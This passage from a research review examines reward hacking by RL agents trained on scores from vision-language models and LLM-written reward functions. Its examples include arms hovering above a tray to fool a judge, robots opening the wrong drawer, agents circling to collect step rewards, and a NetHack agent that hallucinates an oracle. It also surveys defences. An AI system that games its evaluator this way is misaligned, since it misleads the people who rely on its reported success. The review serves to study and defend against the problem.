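The effect of further training depends on the kind of mistake the scorer makes. If it accepts 5% of failures at random, the next 1,000 attempts contain 167 successes, and the program keeps those plus about 42 failures. The success rate rises to 80%, and to 99% a round later. But if all 50 mistakes were the same behaviour, such as hovering just above the goal, and the scorer always accepts it, the agent hovers in 83% of its attempts. The scorer then accepts every attempt, so further training changes nothing. Its accuracy has fallen from 95% to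 17%, although the scorer itself has not changed.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues tested this difference in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), using a simulated robot arm that had to stack a cube or place it in a tray. In each round, a program ran 100 attempts, kept those that a vision-language model accepted, and refitted the arm's controller settings to them. A second version shuffled the model's verdicts among the true successes and, separately, among the true failures. This kept the number of mistakes in each round the same but stopped them from clustering on one kind of failure.

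With Qwen3-VL 8B as the judge and a low camera in front of the tray, the trained arm left the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of attempts, compared with 1.2% for the shuffled version. Its success rate was 75.8%, compared with 92.8% for the shuffled version. This was the largest gap among the eight combinations of judge, task and camera, and the gap was clearly above zero in four of them.

### Image-text similarity as the reward

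In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot using only one reward, CLIP's similarity between a picture of the robot and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". For each of eight poses, they took the agent with the highest CLIP reward from four runs. One of the researchers then watched 100 of its attempts and counted each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The robot succeeded every time at five poses, including the splits and the lotus position, and 64% of the time at putting its hands on its hips. It never stood on one leg or crossed its arms successfully.

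The researchers found the two zero success rates only by watching the agents, because they had picked the agents by CLIP's own score. They attribute the failures to known weaknesses of such models, such as poor spatial reasoning and trouble with unrealistic images. For example, an agent trained with CLIP could not learn to drive a car up a plainly drawn hill until they added realistic textures. Agents learned the harder poses only with the largest public CLIP model.

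Later work scaled the idea up. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) trained one agent on thousands of language goals with an unmodified CLIP and no true reward. It contrasts this with a Minecraft project that adds a sparse completion reward, where available, to the similarity score.

A longer task gives an agent more chances to collect false positives. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, a follow-up to the 2023 experiments with partial matches in Montezuma's Revenge, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) plotted where the agents received similarity rewards. The agents collected them over wide areas, even for falling off cliffs. They also tended to repeat the easiest rewarded action, such as moving in the right direction, instead of going on to the harder action that had to follow.

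Huang and colleagues used altered examples to show why agents can exploit these scorers. They played recordings backwards, put "do not" in front of the instruction, or cut off half of a two-part task. The scorers still gave high similarity scores to the mismatched recordings and instructions.

The table shows scores for agents trained with PPO in three games. The similarity reward here compares the current frame with the instruction, in the style of PixL2R.

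| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, filtered | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity, filtered, plus novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The plain similarity reward was worse than no extra reward in all three games. The filtered version gives a reward only once per instruction, and only if the similarity passes a high threshold, which Huang and colleagues set from examples of correct behaviour. It also reduces the reward for instructions that the scorer marks as fulfilled suspiciously often. If an instruction counted as fulfilled in 40% of the previous round's steps, the reward is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

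The filter tripled the MiniGrid score, but the language reward should be judged by comparing the last row with the novelty bonus alone. Against that baseline, it greatly improved the score in Montezuma's Revenge, barely improved it in MiniGrid, and greatly reduced it in Crafter.

Huang and colleagues argue that rewarding failure (false positives) does more harm than leaving success unrewarded (false negatives). To test this, they gave agents a perfect scorer and then either removed some of its rewards or added small one-off rewards at random places. The added rewards did more harm. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks are unusually long and sparse, which may exaggerate the difference.

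### Robot reward models under optimisation

Agents can also exploit a vision-language model that answers only "success" or "failure". In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to assemble a nut with such answers as its only reward. The predicted reward climbed during training, while true success stayed at zero in all five runs. Gumbsch and colleagues compared the model's answers with the simulator's own reward and found that the model often answered "success" as soon as the gripper picked up the nut.

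*SOLE-R1* trained agents on 40 tasks with a model's progress estimate as the only reward, then compared the highest progress the model reported with what the agent achieved. Agents scored by GPT-5 reached 50% success on seven tasks, and agents scored by Gemini 3 Pro did so on five. In most of the failures, the model's estimate was high but the agent had almost no true success. In a manual review of 100 attempts across all methods, 42% of the errors with GPT-5 were false reports of success, such as reporting a lift when the view of the object was blocked.

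Agents scored by SOLE-R1, which the researchers trained for this purpose, reached 50% on 24 tasks. When they failed, SOLE-R1's estimate was usually low too, so they weren't exploiting it. In the hand review, its most common error (34%) was missing a brief event, such as a latch opening, which left the reward flat. Its rewards were harder to exploit but sometimes too weak to learn from. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro now have stronger successors, which may also be harder to exploit.

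In both studies, checking the true success rate would have revealed the problem. *CriticHack* describes a problem that this check misses. A simulated robot had to open the middle of three drawers, but its starting policy sometimes opened the upper drawer instead. The researchers fine-tuned this policy with Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward, and classified each attempt using the simulator's record of joints and contacts. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward was the simulator's own measure of completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

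Robometer didn't even rate the wrong drawer above the right one. The explanation in *CriticHack* is a standard formula for training that penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point. Under it, the new frequency of each outcome is proportional to

old frequency × average of exp(score/β)

where β is the price of moving away. When β is large, an outcome grows if its average score beats the average over all attempts. Most of the starting policy's failures barely touched a drawer and scored low, so pulling the wrong drawer beat the average comfortably.

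The table uses the formula with β = 0.5, which fits the overall size of the change. It gives all attempts of one kind the same score.

| Outcome | Average score | Before training | Formula | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested drawer opened | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 48% |

The usual accuracy test also hides the problem, because wrong-drawer attempts were a small share of the failures. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

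RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model had the same effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. This is consistent with the finding in *RoboReward* that a scorer's accuracy on unseen attempts correlates strongly (r = 0.83) with the success of the policies trained on it. Accuracy helps predict how much success will rise, but not which failures will rise with it.

The exploit carried over to a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, policies trained on Robometer's score opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained on true completion.

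Harder optimisation can cause the more familiar kind of failure. In a smaller experiment, training only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the robot's motion. As it concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and the success rate fell.

### Frozen scorers, retrained scorers and potentials

All of these agents trained against a frozen scorer, so they could exploit any mistake they found for the whole run. RL-VLM-F and VLM-PBRS instead keep retraining their scorer on labels for images the agent has collected. If the agent settles in a place the scorer misjudges, many of the stored images will show that place. In VLM-PBRS, if the agent spends its first 4,000 steps after the exploration phase in one such place, 29% of the stored images will show it. About 8 of the next 20 random pairs would then compare that place with another one.

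New labels from the vision-language model can correct the small network, which may have been extrapolating to situations it had no labels for. But if the vision-language model itself was wrong, it will probably make the same mistake when it labels the new pictures. Retraining didn't stop RL-VLM-F's agents from settling on worse policies in several of Müller and Kudenko's tasks. None of these studies compares agents trained against frozen and retrained copies of the same scorer, so we don't know how much retraining helps.

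Using the score as a potential removes the incentive for the exploit, provided there is a true task reward. If Robometer's scores for the drawers serve as Φ, the true reward is 1 for success, and the potential is zero at the end, then pulling the wrong drawer returns exactly as much as never touching a drawer. Apart from the constant −Φ(s₀) that every attempt shares, the average return is 0 for wrong-drawer attempts and about 0.17 for all attempts, so by the formula in *CriticHack* wrong-drawer attempts should become rarer. The agent also cannot collect the same score repeatedly, because it loses 0.006 per step by staying at Φ = 0.61 when γ = 0.99.

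The agent can still be drawn to the wrong drawer early in training, because moving from a score of 0.18 to 0.61 earns 0.42 at once, while the loss of 0.61 comes only when the episode ends. PPO programs usually shrink later rewards by an extra factor, often 0.95 per step, and rely on a learned value estimate to make up the difference. While that estimate is still close to zero, a loss 100 steps away counts for about 0.2% of its size. After subtracting the small losses along the way, the agent credits the wrong drawer with about 0.32. It corrects this as the estimate improves, if the run lasts long enough.

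If the program doesn't set the final potential to zero, or a time limit leaves it in place, the agent keeps the discounted 0.61. The potential then becomes a score for the last frame, which is the reward the agents in *CriticHack* exploited.

The protection also disappears if the scorer decides what counts as success, as Robometer does in its published recipe. On drawer attempts, its success detector fired on 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. Three policies trained with that recipe again opened the wrong drawer 11.1 points more often.

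*SOLE-R1* mentions trying the potential form and deciding that the plain score was sufficient, but gives no figures. Its agents had no true reward, so the exact potential form would have given every policy the same return.

### Stricter thresholds and second cameras

The simplest defence is to accept fewer attempts. Guan and colleagues raised the acceptance threshold for Qwen3-VL 8B in some of their settings. In another version, they gave the model a second camera view of every attempt it had accepted. Arms trained on the simulator's true outcomes reached a final success rate of 97.0% in each setting.

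| Task and camera | Original threshold | Stricter threshold | Second camera view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking, angled camera | 85.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Tray, low front camera | 75.6% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Stacking, low front camera | 91.4% | 72.8% | 93.8% |

In the last row, the stricter threshold accepted only about a third of the true successes in a test set, so the arm had little to learn from. Rejecting every attempt in which the model reported that the gripper still held the cube hurt results there by a similar amount, with 71.0% success. The second view never hurt results much, but it requires another camera and a second query for each accepted attempt.

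Gumbsch and colleagues changed the instruction instead of the threshold. A second vision-language model rewrote it up to 100 times, and a program kept each version that did better on clips from a few demonstrations. The measure was

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

so an instruction that rejects everything gets 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. To avoid ending up with one of those, they ran the search ten times and kept the best result.

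On a can-placing task, the new instruction cut false positives from 26.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of successes accepted from 100% to 68.8%. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, it led to a success rate about 20% higher than the original instruction did, and similar to that of a hand-written success test.

The zero may be optimistic because the program measured it on the same clips it had used for the search. Those clips were all successful demonstrations or the beginnings of them, and none involved a wrong object. Some of the winning instructions were also odd. One described a blue stick as red because that matched the model's errors. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) documents the underlying weakness, which is that paraphrasing an instruction can produce a contradictory reward for the same recording.

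### Ensembles and failure examples

An ensemble combines several scorers in the hope that they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues mention voting ensembles of reward models for language-model training but report no measured effect. None of the robot studies tests an ensemble.

The average scores published in *CriticHack* suggest that a simple ensemble of Robometer and RoboReward would not have removed the incentive to pull the wrong drawer. Robometer's average was 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts, and RoboReward's were 0.95 and 0.79. Averaging the two scorers gives 0.78 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.56 for all attempts.

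Another approach is to train the scorer on more failures before using it to train an agent. *RoboReward* creates these failures from videos of successes, either by replacing the instruction with one the robot did not carry out or by cutting the video short. This pipeline produced about 54,000 examples. Rewards from the resulting model trained a real robot better than rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as rewards from people.

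Those examples evidently didn't cover the drawers, since the model rated attempts on the wrong drawer as highly as successes. Failures from actual attempts may work better. Agents exploited SOLE-R1 more often when its training left out such failures and kept only reversed videos.

### Checks against the true state

*CriticHack* proposes a fix for simulators. After each attempt, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the final frames again and scores those. Wrong-drawer attempts then scored 0.19, below the average of 0.27, and training increased their frequency by only 1.9 points, about as much as training on true completion did. The fix needs no labels, but the simulator must be able to reset individual objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudge the neighbouring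 drawers.

A true success signal is the most direct defence. On a physical robot, someone has to supply it, and each training run in *CriticHack* took 5,040 attempts. Automatic checks take less effort but can make mistakes, and *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) describes how a failed attempt then enters the training data as a good example.

Labelling a small sample before training takes much less work. In *CriticHack*, a person or simulator sorts 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make those failures more common.

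This prediction was right in all nine of the paper's simulated training studies, and in seven of them it was made in advance. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube with a similar cube nearby. The researchers tried three arrangements, and the check flagged only one. In the one it flagged, the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two this mistake disappeared.

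The check depends on somebody having thought of the wrong-object category, and its sample goes out of date as the policy improves. Guan and colleagues showed the second problem with a policy that learned only from the simulator's true outcomes, so it had no incentive to exploit the judge. It placed a cube in a tray in 97.0% of attempts, compared with 66.8% for the untrained policy. Hovers with the cube that the judge, Qwen3.8 27B, wrongly accepted fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. But the judge accepted 50% of the remaining hovers, up from 31%.

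More of those hovers were low, where the tray's rim can hide the gap under the cube from the front camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. More than half of the rise also appeared when the program refitted the controller to all attempts rather than to selected ones, so the rise partly reflects how this controller works.

Audits therefore take more work as the agent improves. Hovers made up only 1.75% of the trained arm's attempts, so a person would have to watch about 570 videos to find ten.

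## Do language-model priors reduce or create specification gaming?

The usual alternatives to rewarding an agent with a language model's scores are a sparse reward, from which the agent may learn nothing, and hand-written shaping, which agents also exploit. So a model's hints should be judged by whether they lead to more gaming than a person's would on the same task.

### How people's rewards go wrong

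Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trace many cases of reward hacking to two misjudgements. Designers underestimate how much a small reward adds up to when the agent can collect it repeatedly, as in a racing game where the agent loops through the same checkpoints and never finishes. They also fail to foresee which actions will earn the most reward, for example when the simulator has a bug. If a program drives some of the cars on a motorway and is rewarded for the average speed of the traffic, the cars may learn to block the on-ramps, because merging vehicles slow everyone down.

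A hand-written reward may need correcting in only a few places. PBRR keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. An agent trains on the current reward, and a judge compares its attempts with those of a reference policy. Where the judge and the reward rank two attempts differently, PBRR favors lowering the reward of the worse attempt over raising that of the better one, because a reward that agents exploit is usually too high somewhere. On a set of reward-hacking tasks, PBRR needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The judge in those tests was a program that knew the true reward. A language model might take its place, but only if it doesn't miss the same flaws the designers missed.

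### Reward flooding

Language models can write rewards that lead to specification gaming. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote shaping functions for DoorKey-8×8, a grid room with a key, a locked door and a goal. One function added 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned a high total reward, but it reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts. The paper calls this reward flooding.

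Circling is the better policy under this reward. If three in four of the circling agent's actions are forward steps, it earns 0.015 per step on average. With γ = 0.99, circling for a long time is worth 0.015/0.01 = 1.5. An agent that reaches the goal on step 30 gets about 0.74 for the goal and 0.39 in step rewards, or 1.13 in total.

Another of Haiku's functions gave 0.2 once for picking up the key, 0.25 once for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step in between. An agent standing at the door can earn 1 by holding the key forever. If it opens the door and reaches the goal 15 steps later, it earns about 1.1. The intended behaviour earns only slightly more, so an agent early in training has little reason to discover it. Agents with this function succeeded 29% of the time in a trial of 500 episodes. Haiku then replaced the step reward with a bonus for getting further across the room, and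 success rose to 67%.

Hand-written shaping beat Haiku's one-shot functions on this task. However, some of Haiku's failures came from misreading the game's action numbers, so the gap reflects both specification gaming and plain errors.

The circling agent did no worse than agents without shaping, which almost never succeeded. But its failure is harder to notice because its reward climbs as if it were learning the task, while an unshaped agent's reward stays near zero.

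Warning the model seems to help. The fuller prompt that raised Haiku's one-shot results recommended one-time bonuses, but it also described the interface completely, so it is unclear how much the warning contributed. Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were never run without the warning and may not have needed it.

### Telling the model what to protect

*DrEureka* (2024) provides the cleanest comparison of human and model rewards on one task. Ma, Liang and colleagues trained robot-dog policies in simulation to run at 2 metres per second, then measured their speed on a real robot. GPT-4 wrote the model rewards using Eureka's search, which keeps the reward function whose agent scores highest in the simulator. A simulated robot can often raise that score by straining its motors, so the search favours rewards that leave out safety terms.

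Some of the policies also trained in a simulator that randomly varied properties such as friction and mass, so that the policies would cope with a real floor.

| Who wrote the reward | Who chose the randomization | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | Human engineers | 1.32 m/s |
| GPT-4, no safety instructions | None | 0 m/s |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | None | 1.21 m/s |
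| GPT-4, with safety instructions | Human engineers | 1.35 m/s |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | GPT-4 (average of 16 versions) | 1.66 m/s |

The second and third rows isolate the effect of the instructions, which turned a robot that couldn't walk into one that moved almost as fast as the engineers' version. The first and fourth rows show that the two rewards tied under the same randomization.

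The instructions specified a torso height of 0.34 metres, a level body, smooth leg movements, small changes between actions, and joints kept within their limits. GPT-4 wrote a reward term for each of these and multiplied them by the speed term, so a robot that breaks a joint limit gets no reward on that step, however fast it runs. This is a sensible way to close the loophole, but the researchers had told GPT-4 what to protect.

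In a second task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube, and the researchers knew that the simulator sometimes reported absurdly high spinning speeds. They therefore requested about 0.25 radians per second, adding that faster was acceptable. GPT-4's function gives a reward equal to the speed v up to 0.25, and above that

0.25 + 1 − e^(0.25 − v)

which never exceeds 1.25. A false reading of 50 therefore earns 1.25 instead of 50. This narrows the loophole without closing it, since a high reading still earns up to five times as much as the requested speed. The paper describes the policy as not explicitly rewarded for faster rotation, but the printed function does reward it.

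### Trade-offs that nobody spelled out

A model might also reduce gaming by supplying the common sense that a designer forgets to write down. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests how well Gemini 3 can do this on three tasks from a reward-hacking benchmark: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient, and controlling automated cars on a motorway. The benchmark's creators distinguish three faults in a reward, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists as misweighting, ontological and scope errors. Roughly, misweighting is the wrong balance between the right goals, an ontological error is a poor stand-in for a goal, and a scope error is a measurement that covers too little.

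Each task had two versions of the true objective. In the runs below, Gemini received a detailed description of the objective that another model wrote from the true reward's code. The researchers ranked 500 recorded attempts by Gemini's reward and by the true one. The figures are Kendall's τ between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical.

| Task and true objective | Gemini writes the reward | Gemini compares outcomes |
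|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: balance infections against strictness | about 0 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic: strict, steady rules | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: lowest health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: lower cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A τ of 0.21 means that the two rewards agree on about 60% of pairs, and 0.84 means 92%. Gemini failed on the pandemic and traffic objectives that require balancing competing goals, even when given the description. It scored perfectly on average speed, but cars can raise that measure by blocking the on-ramps, so a model that accurately turns a designer's request into code also reproduces the loophole in the request.

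The last column shows EARS, a method in which Gemini compares outcomes instead of choosing weights. Gemini first helped to draft a few measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition. A program then generated pairs of outcomes, for example few critical cases after a long strict lockdown against more cases under milder rules. Gemini picked the better outcome in each pair, and a solver found weights that fit its choices. EARS made a large difference on the insulin task but almost none on the first traffic objective. With a more ordinary description of that objective, it did worse than writing the reward directly.

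These results concern faulty rewards and do not show whether agents would exploit them, because the researchers did not train agents on Gemini's rewards. The 500 attempts came from agents learning from the true reward, so they probably contain few hacks. A reward could rank all 500 correctly and still give its highest value to behavior that appears in none of them. The researchers also did not run the same test on a hand-written reward.

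### NetHack: a bonus and a task reward that went wrong together

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used the language model Llama 2 to judge the short messages, such as "The door opens," that appear in the dungeon game NetHack. The model compared pairs of messages, and a small network learned from its choices to score each message. During play, the agent received a message's score as a bonus if it passed a threshold. The bonus shrank each time the same message reappeared in an episode, which limited how much the agent could gain from repetition. The bonus was a direct reward, not a difference in potential between successive states.

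Agents trained on the bonus alone lived longer and killed more monsters than agents trained on the game's score, and they even achieved a higher score. They were also less likely to kill their own pet, although the hints in the prompt covered only score, monsters, gold and going deeper. This is some evidence that a language model can contribute common sense that the prompt doesn't state.

The trouble came in a task that gives a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the task reward alone made no progress. With the bonus added, they succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They had learned the following routine:

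1. Survive, for thousands of steps if necessary, until a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate.
3. Approach another monster without attacking it, and survive its attacks.
4. Wait until the hallucination makes that monster look like the oracle.

The success check tests only what the neighbouring character appears to be, so it counted the task as completed. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own produce bad behaviour when combined. The bonus taught the agent to stay alive and fight, and the agent used those skills to exploit the flawed check.

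The result also depended on the prompt's exact wording. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the agents learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. A designer could not have told from the two prompts which one would lead to the hack.

### A potential on top of a flawed task reward

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives a formal definition from earlier work, under which a substitute reward is unhackable relative to the true reward if raising the expected return on the substitute can never lower the expected return on the true one. Exact potential-based shaping satisfies this relative to the task reward, because the two returns differ only by the constant Φ(s₀). A one-time bonus for picking up a key does not, because an agent may take a detour to collect it. Replacing a hand-written bonus with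 a potential therefore removes an opportunity for gaming, whether a person or a model supplies the potential's values.

The guarantee covers only the task reward, though, and in the oracle task that reward was itself flawed. If the hallucination trick takes 3,000 steps and the legitimate search takes 10,000, then with γ = 0.9999 the trick has a discounted return of 50 × 0.74 = 37 and the search 50 × 0.37 = 18. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from both, so the trick has the higher return under any potential.

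A good hint can also lead the agent to the flaw sooner. In the combination lock, even a slightly correct potential makes the first success come much earlier, so if there is a bug at the end of the chain, the agent finds it much earlier too. Agents with a sparse reward avoided the oracle trick only because they never survived long enough to discover it.

Such a case calls for a better check. Klissarov and colleagues also ran a version of the task in which finding the oracle counts only if the player isn't hallucinating. Their agents still did well, though their success rate was lower.

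### Programs that look for gaming

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tried to catch gaming with a rule. After each trial of a generated reward function, a program raises an alarm when the average total reward per episode is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. The alarm then goes into the prompt for the next revision.

The rule catches the circling agent, but it can also flag an agent that is making real progress. One of Haiku's revisions gave 0.5 each for fetching the key and opening the door. An agent that has learned both steps but hasn't yet found the goal earns 1.0 with a success rate near zero, so the rule flags it even though the reward is working.

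The researchers tested the rule by removing it and rerunning training with three seeds. Success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor and from 93% to 95% on DoorKey-8×8. They concluded that false alarms had prompted revisions that made the functions worse.

That explanation is plausible, but the KeyCorridor results are too noisy to establish it. In the same experiment, success fell from 71% to 18% after the removal of a different detector, which could never fire in trials of that length. If false alarms were hurting success, raising the alarm's threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 should have helped, but success fell from 53% to 48%. Lowering it to 0.3, which should have hurt, was followed by a rise to 74%. The paper keeps the rule partly as a modest safeguard on UnlockPickup, but success there was 21% with the rule and 25% without it.

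The rule clearly raised false alarms on simulated running robots. These tasks have no success signal, so the success rate is recorded as zero while the return is in the thousands, and the rule fired after every trial. Haiku responded by removing useful terms from its reward functions. The researchers replaced the rule for these tasks with a comparison of returns in the first and second halves of the trial, which stopped the false alarms but didn't reliably improve the results.

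*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* tests a broader set of six detectors on 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. Their precision was 78.4% and their recall 81.7%. Precision would be lower where gaming is less common. If gaming were ten times rarer and the detectors had the same recall and false-positive rate, only about 27% of the episodes they flagged would involve gaming.

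A rule that compares reward with success also depends on a sound success measure. In the oracle task, the reported success rate was about 30%, so Haiku's alarm would not have gone off. Klissarov and colleagues found the trick by inspecting how the agents played.

### Which side the evidence favours

A language model's direct reward or bonus causes more specification gaming than a sparse reward. The circling, the hallucinated oracle and most of the extra wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack* came from training on a model's hints. However, agents trained on sparse rewards often learned nothing, so a designer may still accept the risk of gaming and watch for it.

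Language models have no measured advantage over hand-written shaping in avoiding specification gaming. GPT-4 matched the engineers on the robot dog only after the researchers told it what to protect, and Haiku's one-shot functions did worse than hand-written bonuses in DoorKey. The pet in NetHack is the best sign of unprompted common sense, but the comparison there was with the game's score, which nobody designed to teach agents to treat pets well.

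The evidence favours using a model's hints as a potential when the designer trusts the task reward, because the protection against gaming then comes from the shaping formula rather than the model's judgment. If the task reward is itself a rough substitute for the real goal, such as average traffic speed, the designer should work on that reward first.

Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which is to train agents on hand-written substitute rewards, on model-written rewards, and on potentials built from each, and then compare how much true reward the agents lose. The pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks could be used for this because they already come with true rewards and hand-written substitutes that agents are known to exploit.
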